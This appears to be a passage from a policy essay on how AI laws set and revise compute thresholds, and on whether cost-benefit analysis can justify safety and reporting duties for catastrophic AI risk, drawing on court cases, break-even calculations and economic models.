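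Opponents often treat a regulator's power to change the thresholds as the most dangerous part of a bill. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes an early critic of the federal FRONTIER Act who conceded that the bill would not end open-source AI but called it awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. The summary of the July version mentions only a power to raise them. With only that power, an official could free small developers from duties but not add any, and companies would lobby mainly for higher thresholds.

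### Why the power has to be in the statute

*Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) shows what can happen when an agency changes a statutory number without permission. The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build or substantially modify a plant that could emit more than 250 tons of an air pollutant a year, or 100 tons in some industries. Plants that could emit at least 100 tons a year also need a separate operating permit. These thresholds suited pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which mostly large plants emit in such amounts, but not carbon dioxide, because a hotel or office building's boiler can produce more than 100 tons of it a year.

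In 2010 the EPA decided that greenhouse gases counted under both permit programmes. It estimated that applying the statutory thresholds would raise the number of operating permits from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million, and the yearly cost of administering them from $62 million to $21 billion. The EPA avoided this by raising the threshold for greenhouse gases to as much as 100,000 tons, up to 1,000 times the figure in the Act.

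The US Supreme Court rejected the change. Justice Scalia wrote that an agency has "no power to 'tailor' legislation to bureaucratic policy goals" by rewriting clear statutory terms. In the Court's view, the absurd number of permits showed that the EPA had misread the Act, and the agency could not fix the problem by changing the Act's numbers. But the Court let the EPA set greenhouse gas limits for plants that already needed a permit because of other pollutants. Those plants produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, compared with the 86% that the EPA's plan would have covered.

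If Congress wrote 10^26 into a statute and said nothing about changing it, a federal agency could not revise the figure, even if algorithms had improved enough to justify 10^25 or too many models had crossed the threshold. Congress can avoid this problem by explicitly giving the agency power to revise the figure. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but said they must still respect powers that Congress has lawfully delegated. State agencies generally face similar limits under state law.

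The EPA extended the law to millions of buildings without changing the 100-ton figure, by changing what counted as a pollutant. An AI regulator could do something similar by changing what counts as training. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is below the American threshold, but if the regulator also counts 5 × 10^25 operations for the synthetic text it was trained on, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. A statute that protects its number therefore also needs to define which operations count toward it.

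### Numbers that change by themselves

A legislature can avoid later decisions by writing an adjustment formula into the law. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year, rounded to the nearest $100. This works for revenue but poorly for the cost of training, because the same inflation-adjusted amount buys more computation as chips improve. At 3% inflation, a $100 million training-cost condition rises to about $109 million in three years. Kumar and Manning cite growth in chip efficiency of 1.65 times a year, so if chip prices kept pace with inflation, the $109 million would buy about 4.5 times as many operations as the original $100 million did.

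A compute number could follow a formula too, for example by halving each year to reflect algorithmic progress. Everyone would know the number years in advance, and lobbying over it would end once the law passed. But estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, and if the legislature chose the wrong rate, the error would grow every year.

The threshold can also depend on the size of the largest existing model. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator applies its requirements for the next three months to any new model that is larger than the current largest or within a factor of 10 of it. This keeps the number of covered models fairly stable, which helps an agency with a fixed staff. Developers would get less certainty, because one company's training run could change other developers' duties. If the largest model grew from 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise from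 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, and a new model at 2 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, even if the new largest model turned out mediocre.

A compute threshold set relative to the largest models would also have missed some of the strongest models of 2026. The largest models used about 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold at one-tenth of that would be 10^26, more than most of that year's Claude models used. A threshold based on how close a model's capabilities are to those of the strongest model would fix this, but it could only be applied after testing, which is too late for duties that apply during training.

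| How the number changes | Certainty for developers | Where the lobbying goes |
|---|---|---|
| New statute, on an agency's advice (SB 53) | High between statutes | The legislature, whenever it reopens the law |
| Agency decision in either direction (EU, SB 1047) | Lower, unless changes come with long notice | The agency, all the time |
| Agency decision, upwards only (FRONTIER Act, July version) | High for exempt developers | The agency, mostly for higher numbers |
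| Formula in the statute | High | The legislature, while it writes the formula |
| Distance from the largest model | Low | The definition and measurement of the largest model |

A legislature can combine the better features of these methods by letting an agency change the number once a year within a range set by statute, say from 10^24 to 10^27, and requiring it to publish its estimate of costs and benefits with each change. A federal agency with that power would not have the EPA's problem, because Congress would have authorised the whole range. A range this wide would still allow large mistakes, so the agency should have to give reasons that a court can review.

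The law also has to say which number applies to a model already in training when the number changes. If it is the number in force when training began, developers can plan, but they also have an incentive to start training before a stricter number takes effect. The legislature could limit this by applying the old number only to models finished within, say, six months of the change.

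## Whether the cost-benefit defence holds for catastrophic AI risk

An agency can publish the costs and benefits of a new compute threshold only if it can estimate them. Legislators wrote frontier AI laws partly to prevent disasters that have never happened, such as a pandemic engineered with a model's help. Estimates for such events are much less reliable than those for polluted water or falling drones.

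### The defence, premise by premise

The cost-benefit defence of a cut-off has five premises:

1. A regulator can estimate the harm that a duty prevents.
2. It can estimate what the duty costs.
3. The harm rises with the metric.
4. The regulator can put a price on both kinds of mistake, covering a harmless case and missing a dangerous one.
5. These facts change slowly enough for the law to keep up.

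If all five are true, the estimates give a range of sensible values and the legislature can pick any number in it. The older thresholds meet these premises to different degrees:

| Premise | Arsenic in water systems | Drone registration | Stricter bank supervision | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Yes, from cancer risks | Roughly, from the energy of a fall | Poorly, because crises are rare | No, for catastrophes |
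| Cost | Yes, though utilities disputed the figures | Yes, registration is cheap | Partly | Yes for reports, poorly for delays |
| Harm rises with metric | Yes, more customers means more people exposed | Yes, heavier drones hit harder | Partly, since assets don't show how fast depositors can leave | Partly, since better methods can replace compute |
| Price of mistakes | Yes | Yes, both are small | Poorly for a missed failure | Only for covering harmless models |
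| Stability | Yes | Yes | No, for a fast-growing bank | No, training becomes much more efficient every year |

Even estimates for familiar hazards can be controversial. In January 2026, the EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting air pollution because doing so implied too much certainty, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). Yet researchers have decades of data on the health effects of air pollution and no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

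The first premise is the weakest for frontier AI because it requires an estimate of harm, and changing the law cannot supply one. Rapid change is also a serious problem, but a legislature can reduce it by letting an agency revise the threshold, and it can add other triggers where compute is a poor guide. Without an estimate of harm, the fourth premise fails too, because the loss from missing a dangerous model is the harm that the duty would have prevented.

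That harm depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how likely it is, and how much less likely the duty makes it. Past pandemics and wars give some idea of how bad it could be. There are only opinions about how likely it is. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The effect of the duty is the least known of the three, because no data show whether a published safety framework makes a catastrophe 1% or 50% less likely.

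The defence is stronger for common harms. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, investigators can count the cases and compare services with and without a safeguard.

### Break-even analysis

When a regulator can't estimate a benefit, it can work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. This uses the F ÷ B rule to find what one would have to believe for the regulation to be worthwhile. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) recommends this method to federal agencies in Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis, for important benefits that have no reliable figure.

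The version of Circular A-4 now in force dates from 2003. OMB replaced it in 2023 but reinstated it in early 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, had criticised the 2003 text for giving little advice on catastrophes whose probabilities are unknown, and named runaway AI as an example. Under that text, agencies are to present several plausible scenarios, but there is no guidance on how to construct them or what to do with the results. The reinstatement brought this problem back. The circular also doesn't bind Congress or state legislatures, so none of the AI statutes had to pass its cost-benefit test.

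Suppose that safety duties cost each of ten developers $20 million a year, or $200 million in all, and that they are meant to prevent an event that would kill a million people. American agencies value a statistical life at $10 million or more, and this example uses $13 million. The figure comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. A million deaths then count as a loss of $13 trillion, and the duties break even if they reduce the yearly chance of the event by

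$200 million ÷ $13 trillion ≈ 0.000015, or about 1 in 65,000

If all the victims would be Americans, the cost is about 59 cents a year per American, and each American's chance of dying that year falls by about 1 in 22 million.

| Change to the example | Necessary reduction in the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 65,000 |
| A life counts as $10 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| The duties cost ten times as much | 1 in 6,500 |
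| The event kills 10,000 people | 1 in 650 |
| The event kills 50 people | About 1 in 3 |

Whether the duties are worth their cost depends heavily on the size of the disasters they prevent and little on the value placed on a life. California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. If disasters never got much bigger than that, the duties would have to prevent one about every three years to justify their cost of $200 million a year.

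These figures are reductions in the risk, not levels of risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the duties is 1 in 1,000, the duties have to remove 1.5% of that risk to pay for themselves. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, they have to remove 15%. If it is 1 in 100,000, they can't pay for themselves even if they eliminate the risk. Two people who disagree about the duties can therefore find out whether they disagree about how large the risk is or about how much the duties reduce it.

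The same method can test where a compute threshold is set. On the earlier assumptions, lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would cover about 15 more models and cost about $75 million a year. To justify that cost, duties on those models alone would have to reduce the yearly chance of the million-death event by about 1 in 173,000. If lowering the threshold again to 10^24 added another 150 models, the additional cost would be $750 million a year and the necessary reduction about 1 in 17,000, even though most of those models would be weaker. At some point the necessary reduction becomes implausible, and the threshold should go no lower. Finding that point requires some view of how dangerous the smaller models are.

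### The cost of waiting

The $200 million excludes losses from delaying useful models. Suppose each developer has to hold back its main model for a month, and a month's use is worth $500 million to the developer and its customers. The ten delays cost $5 billion a year, 25 times the compliance cost. With this cost included, the duties break even only if they reduce the yearly chance of the event by about 1 in 2,500.

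Delay can also lead to deaths. If a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 people a year, a month's delay would mean about 830 more deaths, a loss of nearly $11 billion at $13 million per life. Adding the loss from this one delay to the compliance cost would raise the necessary reduction in risk to about 1 in 1,200.

Estimates of the cost of delay are easy to inflate. Customers who wait for a new model can usually still use the old one or a rival's, so they lose only the difference in value between that model and the new one. A month's delay also has some benefit if software companies use it to repair weaknesses that the new model can find. But if a duty blocks release, the delay is probably still the largest cost, and a regulator that counts only lawyers, auditors and tests leaves it out.

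### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, chose values for the unknown quantities and calculated how much society should spend on reducing catastrophic AI risk. He starts from the fact that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the population. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per person, about $85,000.

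In the model, people decide how much of their income to spend on safety over a decade, at the end of which AI may kill everyone. The chance of that is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here x is spending, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of the risk that spending could remove, and α is how effective the spending is. People should spend until the value of the expected lives saved by the last dollar equals the value of consuming that dollar. In Jones's main case, the risk starts at 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable share. He gives no weight to future generations.

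In Jones's model, the best amount to spend on reducing catastrophic AI risk is 15.8% of GDP every year if the starting risk is 1%, and this spending lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mainly those that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he can't tell exactly what the right number is.

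The percentages are hard to reconcile with the inputs. If GDP per person is $85,000 a year, 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. But at $10 million per life, lowering a person's chance of death from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but count ten years of spending as one.

For any spending to be worthwhile under Jones's test, its effectiveness multiplied by what people would pay to remove the removable risk must exceed 1. His main case scores 3. Dividing by ten to correct for the length of the period gives 0.3, so the best amount to spend would be zero. A starting risk of 5%, the lower of the two survey medians, would raise the corrected score to 1.5.

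The model still shows why spending large sums can be reasonable, since removing even a 1% risk of death for everyone is worth a great deal. But the result depends heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk, and Jones had to assume a figure for that, so the model is a poor argument for any particular duty. The $200 million in the example would be wasted if the duties didn't reduce the risk, even though it is less than a thousandth of 1% of American GDP.

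### Extreme outcomes and invented probabilities

Jones's main simulations never let the starting risk exceed 2%. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, warned that simulations of this kind very likely give too little weight to large but unlikely disasters. He put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5% and above 20°C at about 1%, based on 22 studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide and an allowance for further gases that warming would release. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but his argument doesn't depend on them, because past experience can't show the probability of an unprecedented event.

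What matters is how fast the probability falls as the disaster gets bigger. Take two invented cases that agree about the smallest disasters:

| Deaths | Chance, falling fivefold at each step | Expected deaths | Chance, falling twentyfold at each step | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 40 | 1 in 40,000 | 2.5 |
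| 1 million | 1 in 12,500 | 80 | 1 in 800,000 | 1.25 |
| 10 million | 1 in 62,500 | 160 | 1 in 16 million | 0.6 |

If the chance falls twentyfold at each step, a regulator can safely ignore the biggest disasters. If it falls fivefold, the biggest disasters account for most of the expected deaths, and a regulator who stops counting at a million deaths misses more than half of the total in the table. Statisticians call this second kind of distribution fat-tailed. A few years of minor AI incidents would look much the same in both cases.

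In Weitzman's model, the fat tail makes the expected loss infinite unless the analyst puts a finite value on the survival of civilisation. The policy advice then depends heavily on that value, which nobody can observe.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the infinite result comes from assuming that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. On that assumption, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10^20 or less. People accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would ruin them, so Nordhaus would treat such a loss as extremely but not infinitely bad. He also pointed out that the worst outcomes should affect a policy only if the policy can prevent them. The severity of a catastrophe therefore does not help justify a reporting duty that would do nothing to stop it.

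Large finite losses cause a similar problem. If an AI catastrophe could kill all eight billion people, valuing each life at $13 million puts the loss at about $104 quadrillion, and duties costing $200 million break even if they lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 520 million. No evidence could confirm or refute an effect that small, so almost any duty would pass the test. The opposite policy would pass too, because a critic could say that the duties help a less careful foreign developer and thereby raise the chance of extinction by 1 in 520 million, which would cancel the whole benefit.

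The million-death example is less vulnerable to this objection. Covid-19 killed more than seven million people, so a disaster of that size has a real precedent, although AI's contribution to one is still a guess. Leaving out the distant future also helps the defence. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that counting trillions of future people would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and that democratic governments can't base policy on this. They maintain that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

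A regulator that justifies duties by a small probability of disaster should therefore explain how the duties would prevent the disaster, and compare them with other uses of the money. If a government could reduce the chance of a pandemic more by spending $200 million on detecting new viruses than the duties would, the duties are a poor choice even if they pass the break-even test.

### Guarding against the worst case

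Economists often distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. Sunstein (2024) argues in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that break-even analysis still works if the uncertainty has limits. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, even if nobody knows which figure in the range is most likely. But if the benefits and the harms of a technology could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, break-even analysis gives no answer.

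Regulators in that position might turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and caution doesn't cost a great deal. He would not apply it everywhere, because a society that paid heavily to eliminate each of 20 possible catastrophes might have nothing left for dangers that are less extreme but almost certain. He also warns that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

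By these conditions, maximin supports a duty to report dangerous incidents, which gives up almost none of AI's benefits. It gives much weaker support to a ban. Most disputes are about measures in between, such as a wait before release, and Sunstein accepts that the hardest cases require judgement rather than a rule. When the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he is inclined to take strong precautions and accept that some may turn out to be unnecessary.

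Farber prefers a method that also counts the best case. The regulator gives the worst outcome a weight w, according to how cautious it wants to be, and the best outcome the remaining weight:

score = w × worst case + (1 − w) × best case

Suppose a powerful new model is ready for release, and the possible results in billions of dollars are as follows:

| Option | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
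| Release at once | +50 | −500 |
| Test for three months, then release | +45 | −50 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

Testing first scores higher than immediate release if w is above about 1%, and higher than a ban if w is below about 47%. People with very different attitudes to danger could therefore agree on testing. But if three months of tests improved the worst case only from −500 to −490, testing would score higher than immediate release only if w were above a third, and a ban would then score higher than either. So this method also depends on knowing what a duty achieves, and someone has to decide which worst case is plausible enough to include.

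### What reports are worth

Reporting duties are especially valuable while these facts are missing, because reports can improve later decisions even if they prevent no harm themselves. Farber cites an estimate that early information about the thresholds for abrupt climate change could be worth as much as 3% of gross world product.

Suppose officials could delay the release of new models at a cost of $5 billion. The delay would prevent $30 billion of harm if the models are dangerous and none if they are safe. Officials put the chance of danger at 10%, so the expected benefit is $3 billion and they don't require the delay. If they could learn for certain from reports whether the models were dangerous, they would delay only dangerous ones, for a net gain of $25 billion. There is a 10% chance of that gain, so the reports have an expected value of $2.5 billion.

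Real reports are much less informative, but even a 1% chance of settling the question would make them worth $25 million. The reports required by the Commerce Department's abandoned rule would have cost companies about $1 million a year in total, at the hourly rate assumed earlier.

Developers can gain from this too. If officials thought the chance of danger was 20%, the expected benefit of the wait would be $6 billion and they would require it. There would then be an 80% chance that the models were safe, and reports that proved this would save $5 billion.

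Information is useful only if someone acts on it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings about the bank when it failed. An AI regulator would gain nothing from reports that it lacked the staff to read or the power to act on. Reports of small incidents also help only if those incidents warn of larger ones. The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a danger while the damage was still small, but a pathogen designed with a model's help might give no such warning.

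This is a good reason to set the line for reporting well below the line for expensive duties. If both lines are at 10^26 operations, the regulator never hears about smaller models and can't discover that some are dangerous. A lower reporting line would supply part of the evidence missing from the first premise. The case for it depends only on the possibility that officials might make a better decision about a costly duty, not on belief in a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction.

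A duty that blocks release needs a stronger justification. In the example with a month's delay, it has to reduce the chance of a million deaths about 26 times as much as the $200 million package alone. Officials should therefore have evidence about the specific model, such as a successful simulated attack or a serious incident, rather than only a compute figure. They need good reason to think that the expected harm exceeds the cost of the delay, but not proof that a disaster will happen.

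### How reporting duties grow

Opponents can reply that light duties rarely stay that way, because once a law has defined a group of companies and an agency has a list of them, adding another duty takes little effort. The 10^26 figure began as a trigger for reports to the government, and state laws now also use it for safety frameworks and audits. Similarly, the 250-gram cut-off for drones began as a trigger for registration, and a committee soon proposed using it to decide which drones could fly over people.

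If a duty to file a $67,000 report grows into a $5 million package of tests and audits, it has to prevent about 75 times as much harm to be worthwhile. Companies that accepted a low threshold for the report would have good reason to feel misled.

However, legislators should add duties if the reports reveal serious incidents, and a promise never to do so would waste much of the information's value. The reply is strongest against duties added without new evidence, as when a legislature requires audits above an existing threshold because the threshold is already there.

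A statute can make that harder by giving each duty its own cut-off and requiring a separate estimate of costs and benefits before an agency adds another duty. It can also let the reporting duty expire after, say, five years unless the legislature renews it. The agency would then have to show what it had learned from the reports and which decisions they had changed.
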